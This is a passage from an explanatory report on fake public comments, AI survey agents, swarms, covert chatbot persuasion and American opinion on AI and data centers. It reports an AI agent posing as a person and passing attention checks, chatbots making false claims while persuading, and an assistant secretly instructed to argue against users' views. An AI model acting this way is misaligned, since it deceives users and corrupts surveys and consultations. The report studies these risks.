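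That 24 percent is far below the roughly 80 percent of comments that the Attorney General's office found to be fake. This may be partly because invented people can't answer a survey, and people who did comment are more likely to reply to an email about it. A denial is good evidence that a particular comment was fake, but the share of respondents who deny their comments is a poor estimate of the share of comments that were fake.

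### What the public wanted

The balance of opinion in the comments depended heavily on which ones an analyst left out. The table uses Emprata's counts.

| Comments counted | Against repeal (%) | For repeal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 21.8 million | 60 | 39 |
| Without addresses from one disposable-email service | 38 | 61 |
| Each distinct text counted once | 99 | 1 |

The second row excludes about 7.75 million comments, nearly all of them against repeal and in almost the same words. These were crudely disguised and easy to catch, while millions of fakes with stolen identities stayed in. This partial screening left a majority for repeal that was almost entirely fake. Subtracting all the fakes that the state's investigators found leaves about 4 million comments, of which roughly nine in ten or more oppose repeal.

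Counting only distinct texts removes both kinds of fakes, but also every real person who signed a form letter. The people who remain probably care more about the issue than most. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 comments that belonged to no campaign and found only three that clearly supported repeal. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, matched 646,041 such comments to congressional districts and found strong support for net neutrality in both Republican and Democratic districts.

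A survey is a better guide to what the wider public thought, since the researchers choose whom to ask. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* reports that just before the FCC's vote, 83 percent of 1,077 registered voters opposed repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans. Respondents first read a short briefing and arguments from both sides, so the result shows what people thought after learning about the issue. Many may have had no opinion beforehand. The Program's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* reports that 86 percent were opposed in a second survey, which was conducted after the repeal and added the FCC's argument. The 3-point difference is within the margin of error.

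### When every fake is different

Kao could find the 1.3 million disguised comments because they all made the same points in the same way. A language model can give each comment its own argument, tone and personal story, which leaves no template to find. An operator who also spreads the comments over normal waking hours will defeat the timing test. Investigators can still check where the names and addresses came from.

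Responses to online surveys can also be fabricated. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in questionnaires while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, questions meant to catch people who are not reading carefully. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions that reveal a machine if answered correctly because most people cannot answer them.

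In a close race, a few such agents could change who seems to be winning. Suppose that 735 of the 1,500 people in a poll support one candidate and 720 support the other, a lead of 49 to 48 percent. Adding 16 fake supporters of the second candidate, about 1 percent of the sample, would put that candidate ahead. Reversing a lead takes just over the lead multiplied by the sample size, so a 15-point lead in this poll would take more than 225 fakes.

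Westwood demonstrated what an AI agent can do but did not measure how many are already taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the danger and conflate separate risks, though they agree that survey contamination is a substantial problem. Another study concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Both research teams include employees of Prolific, which recruits people for online surveys and so has an interest in the answer. A low count is also hard to interpret, since researchers can only count the agents they detect.

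Some survey responses that look like AI come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry in which people fill in surveys for money, share tips on getting past screening, and buy and sell worker accounts. A survey company could therefore block every AI agent and still have many fraudulent respondents.

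### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Fake comments to an agency mislead the officials who read them, and fake accounts on social media can also mislead the public about what other people think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time and work toward a shared goal while varying what they say. By joining many communities at once, a swarm could create a synthetic consensus, the false impression that most people agree.

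Such an impression could be persuasive because agreement among independent people is evidence. Suppose hearing one neighbor endorse a claim doubles the odds that it is true. If ten neighbors reached the same conclusion independently, the odds should rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if the ten "neighbors" are accounts run by one operator, the odds should at most double, and someone who mistakes them for independent people will become far too confident. A swarm can therefore change the preferences people actually hold, as well as fabricate expressed ones.

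The article's evidence is more limited than its warnings, and it does not document a swarm that changed a country's opinions. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, and fabricated videos and images appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns. A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will use them as training data. The main historical case the article discusses is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of that campaign, which relied on human staff, but they describe the harms as conditional.

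Their proposals focus on how accounts behave rather than whether what they post is true. Platforms would continuously look for coordination unlikely to arise by chance, and outsiders would audit the results. An international network of researchers would share evidence, and platforms would stop paying for views from fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, which also tend to appear in sudden bursts. A detector strict enough to catch good imitations would flag some real movements too, much as the same-second test flagged Fight for the Future's comments.

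### Proving that a commenter is a person

If neither a comment's text nor its timing shows whether the commenter is real, an agency could ask for proof. The FCC's website was supposed to confirm commenters' email addresses, but Hitlin and colleagues found that only 3 percent of comments had definitely gone through that check. Sending everyone a confirmation link would have exposed many stolen identities, because the real owners would have received the message. It would have been less effective against the 7.7 million comments from California, since a person who invents a disposable address can usually open its inbox. It would also have shut out the 10 percent of commenters who gave no email address, unless they had another way to take part.

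A stronger option is proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different person. But millions of people online have no official identification, and collecting fingerprints or face scans creates privacy risks. Schroeder and colleagues add that criminals can hijack verified accounts and whistleblowers and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely. Agencies told GAO that probing commenters' identities could discourage people from commenting. One compromise is for a trusted organization to verify people and then let them post anonymously, though some would probably sell their credentials, as survey workers already sell their accounts.

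To detect stolen names in a public consultation, an agency may only need to contact a random sample of the people named in each large batch of comments, so most commenters would never have to prove anything. If 30 percent of the names in a batch are stolen and their owners are as likely to reply as anyone else, the chance that nobody in 20 replies denies having written the comment is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But this method fails if the names are invented and an AI agent answers the emails. An agency that wants to know how many people hold a view would do better to invite a random sample of residents by mail, because an operator cannot add fake people to the list of households.

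## Covert campaigns and persuasive chatbots: when manipulation changes minds

A covert campaign aimed at the public tries to change what people want, whereas fabricated comments only misrepresent it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Investigators and researchers generally agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump, either by winning him votes or by persuading disaffected liberals to stay home or back a third party. About 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its posts on Twitter, though many may have scrolled past them.

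### Where the Russian posts went

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and asked them afterward how they had voted. The researchers also collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They could then check whether people whose feeds contained more Russian posts had changed their views more.

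Most feeds contained very few Russian posts. About 15 people, 1 percent of the panel, received 70 percent of the Russian material, and 10 percent of the panel received 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favored Trump.

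Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote. Their best estimate was that the posts had reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

The top of that interval is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, although Hillary Clinton would also have needed to win states she lost by more. For nearly all the issue questions, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a shift of up to 6 points is still possible. Most of the posts went to a small group of people, nearly all Republicans, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts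 would have affected a Democrat who saw hundreds.

Exposure was not random, since people choose whom to follow, and the researchers knew which posts appeared in a feed but not whether its owner read them. They did not study Facebook, where 126 million people could have seen Russian material over two years, or the effect of hacked documents. Eady and colleagues also say the campaign may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, making them doubt the election.

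### Four links in a chain

Manipulation has shifted public opinion only if a campaign existed, reached people, changed their views, and used deceptive or exploitative means. If an investigator is 90 percent sure of each of these, and the four are independent, the investigator should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true.

For the Russian campaign, the first and last links are strong because Twitter identified the accounts and they were posing as Americans. The second link holds for a small group, and no evidence supports the third. The campaign tried to manipulate people but, as far as anyone can tell from Twitter, did not shift opinion. For Colin Powell's speech on Iraq, the last link is in doubt because people still dispute whether the government meant to mislead anyone.

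Each link also needs its own kind of evidence. Account records can establish that a campaign existed, and browsing data or feeds can show whom it reached. Panels and experiments can test whether it changed anyone. An investigator has to find out what the organizers knew and what they hid to learn whether the campaign used deception.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Experiments with AI chatbots provide much stronger evidence for the third link. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk to voters about elections in three countries. A brief conversation moved people toward the candidate they liked less, even late in the 2024 race between Trump and Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment tested open advocacy.

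Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much broader test in Britain. They collected 76,977 responses using 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. Averaged across the conditions, the conversations moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

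The researchers varied the models' instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, although many people fear this kind of targeting most. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from tailoring. It found no clear benefit from conversation over a generic message, whereas in the British experiment a chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text the model had written.

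Small models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. An organization with a modest budget could do the same.

The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to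 make things up. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Science News. Models that quickly produce many claims seem to persuade people through the number of claims, and also to get more of them wrong.

A later set of experiments supports this explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over a group that had received extra coaching disappeared.

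The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Even a small effect is notable so long after a single conversation, but a poll taken the following year would miss most of the original change. A change in opinion also may not carry over to behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not always the ones that led to action.

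### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but people ordinarily ask chatbots mostly about other things. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to do it more gradually.

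Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual, covert persuasion. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

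The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which chance could easily explain, and the conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up, even though the researchers had chosen it for its links to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted assistant had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end that share had reached 60 percent. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations.

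The other reason is that a passing mention persuades people less than a discussion. The secret instruction increased the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who received the argument, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The remarks about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

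Even this gentle approach made users slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment made persuasion easier by using an issue on which few Americans have firm views and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But it may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

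The Twitter study by Eady and colleagues could only rule out effects about six times as large as this one, so it could not have detected a covert campaign this effective.

### Writing assistants and feeds

Covert influence can change opinion more when the user has already chosen the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It gave some participants a balanced view of the benefits and harms, and others a more positive view. The slant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of arguments about basic income. More than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

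A writing assistant has the same advantage, because it makes suggestions while a person works out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases favoring one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a later survey. This resembles manipulation more than the chatbot debates do, since someone who accepts a suggested phrase may later remember the thought as their own.

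The algorithms that choose what people see on social media reach far more people, but the evidence that they change political opinions is weaker. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but after three months their political attitudes had not changed significantly. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the number of hostile partisan posts in people's X feeds for ten days shifted how warmly they felt toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could show how an algorithm affects a whole country's conversation over a decade, because the people the participants talked to still had the usual feed.

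A feed may also influence people without anyone intending it, since its designers may only have wanted people to stay longer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which a system recommends whatever a person is likely to click on, the person comes to like what they see, and the system learns from the new clicks.

### Reach times effect

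The size of a national shift depends on how many people a campaign reaches as well as how much it changes each of them:

change in national average = share of the public reached × average change among those reached.

Suppose a campaign gets 2 percent of adults to have a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 British study. The national average would move by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points on a 100-point scale. By the time of a follow-up like that study's, only 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points would remain. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error on the change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 2.6 points, ten times the initial shift.

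By the same arithmetic, the imaginary 12-point rise in support for a city-center driving charge would be hard to produce. If each open conversation raised the chance of support by 21 points, 57 percent of adults would need to have one shortly before the second poll. That figure is probably too low, since opponents of basic income moved less than supporters in the American experiment. If everyone in the country used a covertly slanted assistant instead, that would account for about 1 of the 12 points.

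*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness because it varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a message that reaches half the country and moves those people by 1 point shifts the average by 0.5 points, while one that reaches 1 percent of the country and moves them by 10 points shifts it by 0.1.

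For now, chatbots have limited reach in politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. These shares could rise as people use chatbots in more parts of their daily lives.

The formula leaves out anything that happens after the message arrives. People may pass an argument on, increasing the national effect, or a rival campaign may answer it, reducing the effect. A campaign that concentrates on one district can also cause a large local shift while the national average barely moves. A shift of a third of a point is too small for any poll to register, but it is enough to decide some elections.

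### When persuasion gets cheaper

If AI makes it cheaper to persuade each person, campaigns may try to reach many more people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that changing one voter's mind costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. Their chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. A serious limitation is that campaigns could expand their usual methods much more easily than they could expand chatbot persuasion.

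*Polarization by Design* models an elite that pays to shift public opinion. When the elite has no later decisions to plan for, it pays for just enough support to win a majority. Moving opinion by a distance x costs c(x), which rises more and more steeply as x grows. If the policy is worth H to the elite, the elite will pay for a shift of up to Δ, the distance at which c(Δ) = H.

Suppose H is 1 and the cost is 25x². Then Δ is 0.2, so the elite will buy a majority if at least 30 percent of the public already agrees. If AI cuts the cost by three-quarters, Δ doubles to 0.4, and 10 percent agreement is enough. Halving the cost, which is roughly the most that Chen and colleagues' figures would justify, raises Δ only to about 0.28.

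In the model, an elite that plans ahead may weaken support for a policy it currently wants. Suppose 70 percent of the public supports that policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If it does, it will have to bring support down by 20 points. Because large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, it does better to start now. With the costs above, and counting next year's costs in full, the cheapest plan is to reduce support to about 63 percent this year and go the rest of the way only if necessary. A single elite never moves opinion away from an even split in the model, and the public becomes divided sooner when persuasion is cheaper.

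Competition can reverse this. If a rival will take over next year and can afford to move opinion by only 20 points, the current elite has a reason to push support above 70 percent, where the rival cannot overturn the majority. Such positions are "semi-lock" regions in the model. Cheaper persuasion may therefore make a public more divided or more united, depending on where opinion starts.

Either pattern could mislead an investigator, who is unlikely to suspect a government of causing a decline in support for its own policy and may mistake near-agreement for the result of a convincing argument. But the model assumes that the elite can shift opinion as far as its budget allows, and the experiment with the slanted assistant suggests that covert influence is harder to achieve. The model also counts both honest information and deception as persuasion, so it predicts how much an elite will try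 to move opinion but not whether it will manipulate people to do so.

### The same argument from two sources

The difference between honest persuasion and manipulation may lie entirely outside the message. Suppose a woman is undecided about basic income, and her assistant mentions a true finding that counts against it. She believes that the assistant is neutral, and that a neutral assistant would have a 60 percent chance of mentioning such a finding if basic income were a bad policy and a 20 percent chance if it were a good one. By Bayes' rule, she should go from 50 to 75 percent sure that the policy is bad.

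But if the assistant has instructions to argue against basic income, it would have brought up the finding either way, so she can infer nothing from the mention itself. She should judge only the finding, knowing that someone selected it. The same true sentence would be fair argument from a campaign's own chatbot, because she would know to allow for its purpose, but it is manipulation when an assistant hides that purpose.

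Her survey answers would not reveal which had happened. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this. In one of their experiments, a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some people it was an AI and others it was human. The two groups' opinions moved by the same amount, and five weeks later there was still no significant difference between them, so no one could have told from the attitude data alone which group had been lied to.

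People are not good at detecting false claims in these conversations either. In the 2026 British study, whether listeners thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Researchers also disagree about where manipulation begins. Franklin and colleagues discuss a test proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which influence is manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A chatbot that offers reasons would usually pass. They also describe a stricter standard, under which people should be able to understand correctly why they hold a preference. The woman with the slanted assistant does not meet this standard, because she would say that a neutral source had informed her.

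A flood of claims is harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. If so, AI advocacy would be somewhat exploitative even when done openly. But opinions people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders.

Deception is also hard to establish when a model misleads people by accident. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be truthful, yet the chatbots made more inaccurate claims for one side than for the other, according to Nature Asia. No one had planned this imbalance. A campaign would have less of an excuse if it knew its chatbot was less accurate when arguing for its candidate and used it anyway.

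To settle such cases, an investigator would need the system's instructions and evidence of what its operators knew. Outsiders can gather some evidence without these. Velez and colleagues propose sending a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in its replies. A sudden shift in those replies would show that the chatbot had changed, but its developer might have corrected an old bias instead of introducing a new one.

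## American views of AI and data centers: applying every test to a shift under way

American opinion turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, only in 2025 and 2026, and it may still be changing. Researchers have had much less time to study this shift than the Iraq polls of 2003 or the Russian posts of 2016. According to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), the United States had more than 3,000 working data centers in February 2026, and companies were developing at least 1,500 more. In the November midterm elections, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers.

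*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares Pew Research Center surveys from January and August 2026. The share of adults who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and the share who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent. Only 4 percent thought they were mostly good for either.

Other pollsters found the same shift. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that the share of voters who opposed building data centers in their local area rose from 26 percent in March 2025 to 52 percent in December and 65 percent in April 2026. In polls for POLITICO, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January 2026 to 41 percent in July, according to BTW Media. POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds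 as midterms near* (2026) reports that it reached 50 percent in October.

Views of AI in general followed a different course. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

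*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between a survey in February and March and another in June and July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. The two trends therefore need separate explanations.

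### What the questions measured

In 2021, Pew's question about AI began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)", as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Some of the 15-point rise since 2021 may come from the new wording. Roser also found more negative than positive views in four other surveys that worded the question differently. Their agreement makes the current imbalance more credible, but it doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

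Wording matters even more for data centers. In March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). At about the same time, Annenberg found 49 percent opposed, but its question left out the word "AI" and let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. In July, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group, offered voters a compromise. Only 29 percent said communities should limit construction, while 42 percent chose disclosure of energy use and stronger rules to protect residents. Comparing Gallup's March figure with ARI's July figure would wrongly suggest that opposition had collapsed, because a trend can only be measured when one pollster repeats the same question.

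Even then, the mix of people answering can change. Pew asked its January question only of the 75 percent of adults who had heard of data centers (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 185*, 2026). More people have heard of them since. If Pew used the same filter in August, more people got the question, and the national figures could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

| Data centers are mostly bad for | All adults, January (%) | Adults who had heard of them, January (%) | All adults, August (%) |
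|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 53 | 54 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 40 | 49 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 16 | 21 |

This effect alone could have raised the national figures only as far as the middle column. They would have reached it if every adult had heard of data centers by August and the newcomers had thought the same as the people who already knew about them in January. The August figures match or exceed that column on every item, even though many people were still unfamiliar with data centers. Newcomers could explain this if they were far more negative than everyone else, but 76 percent of them would have had to answer "mostly bad" on quality of life. It is much more likely that people who already knew about data centers came to think worse of them.

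Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Pew questioned 8,512 people in January and 10,548 in August, so the margin of error on the change is about 2 points. If more people who dislike technology had answered the later surveys, views of AI would have become more negative too, but those views held steady in the Annenberg surveys. There is also little reason to think people had been hiding their opposition. They mostly answered online, with no interviewer to please, and 36 percent of people in POLITICO's January poll said they neither supported nor opposed a data center near their home.

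### Seven months of turnover

If the maximum rate calculated for opinion on same-sex relationships applies here, generational turnover can shift American opinion by at most 1.6 points a year, or about 0.9 points in seven months. Pew's five items rose by 9 to 19 points in that time.

The actual effect of turnover was smaller still. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January, 54 percent of adults under 30 thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26 percent of those 65 and over. If people entering and leaving the adult population differed by the same 28 points, turnover would have added about 0.2 points by August. It would add 3 or 4 points over a decade if today's young adults keep their views.

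Turnover cannot explain the 14-point rise in concern about AI between 2022 and 2023 either, because that is several times the most it could produce between any two surveys in those years.

### What people could have learned

In December 2025, a majority of Americans had heard little or nothing about data centers, according to *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025). The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that the share of voters who were "very aware" of data center construction rose from 37 percent in February 2026 to 45 percent in May.

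People who had heard more about data centers were more negative about them. In Pew's January survey, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. The news may have turned people against data centers, but people who already disliked them may also have followed the news more closely.

The reasons people gave also suggest that information contributed to the shift. Among opponents of data centers in Gallup's March survey, 50 percent mentioned local resources, 22 percent quality of life and 20 percent their living costs, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only 14 percent expressed negative views of AI in general, which helps explain how opinion on data centers could worsen while opinion on AI stayed level. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, a smaller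 share than opposed a local data center.

Some of what people learned may have been wrong. Electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in 2025, but old infrastructure and extreme weather contributed, according to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). It cites a consulting firm's report that data centers had not yet driven up prices nationally, though they have been linked to higher prices on the PJM grid, which serves parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Someone who blames data centers for their electric bill may therefore be right in Ohio but mistaken in California.

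POLITICO's January poll offers only weak evidence against the idea that construction itself changed people's minds. If it had, opinion should have moved furthest where companies were building, yet 53 percent of people within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. But the poll measured support only once, before most of the shift, and its figures mostly concern older buildings. Cities contain 87 percent of existing data centers, while companies plan to build most new ones in rural areas, according to *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Radde, 2026). Roughly a quarter of respondents also did not know what a data center was or described it wrongly, so some may have been mistaken about living near one.

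Some of the opposition could be thermostatic, a reaction to companies continuing to build. This explains opposition to new construction better than it explains Pew's results, because Pew asked whether data centers were good or bad, not whether there should be more of them. A thermostatic reaction could still have affected those results if people were judging the whole industry, since its total effect on water and electricity grows with each new data center.

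News about AI itself seems to have had less influence. A September survey reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), taken after warnings about rogue AI agents, found 73 percent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, compared with 55 percent in March. Worry about job losses has risen, as McClain and Park report, without raising overall concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), however, describes a rise in concern that did not appear in answers to Pew's and Quinnipiac's broader questions.

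### Parties that moved apart on AI

Pew's national figure for concern about AI stayed flat because two large shifts in opposite directions offset each other. The party figures in the table for 2021 to 2025 come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and those for 2026 come from Roser. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

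| More concerned than excited about AI (%) | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | – | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 50 | 52 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 among Republicans. Over the same period, the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, who championed the AI industry. Republicans moved toward their leader's position, as supporters did in the Danish welfare reforms, but in this case Democrats also moved away from it.

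The gap between the parties grew by 6 points between June 2025 and June 2026, barely more than the margin of error of about 5. The 20-point swing since 2023 is far too large to be chance. Company reputations show a similar split. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

The shift has other possible explanations besides the obvious one, a cue from Trump. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat could therefore have become more worried because she distrusted the people now in charge of regulation, without following anyone's cue about AI. The figures also group people by their current party, so some of the change could come from people switching parties. Trump's support for the industry also cannot explain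 the 15-point rise among Democrats between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president.

Whatever influence Trump has had, he has not persuaded most Republicans that AI is developing at the right pace. In September 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said it was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

### Parties that moved together on data centers

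Opposition to data centers grew even among Trump's supporters, who would have warmed to them if they had followed him on this issue too. In POLITICO's polls, opposition to a nearby data center rose between January and July from 26 to 33 percent among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, and from 33 to 53 percent among those who had voted for his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris. Because the polls group people by how they voted in 2024, changes in party loyalty cannot easily explain these increases.

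Trump and Harris voters moved in the same direction but not equally far, so this is only partly parallel updating. Support for a nearby data center fell by similar amounts, 11 points among Trump voters and 14 among Harris voters. But many former supporters among Trump voters became neutral or unsure, while former supporters among Harris voters turned against data centers.

Party politics might explain about 4 points of the 13-point national rise in opposition to data centers. This rough estimate assumes that Harris voters are 30 percent of adults and that, without political cues, their opposition would have risen 7 points, as it did among Trump voters, instead of 20. The extra 13 points among Harris voters would then add about 4 points nationally (0.30 × 13). But if Trump's enthusiasm kept his own voters from turning further against data centers, the shift would have been larger without him,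 and 7 points is too low a baseline for everyone else. Harris voters may also have reacted more strongly to the same facts, since Democrats tend to care more about the environment.

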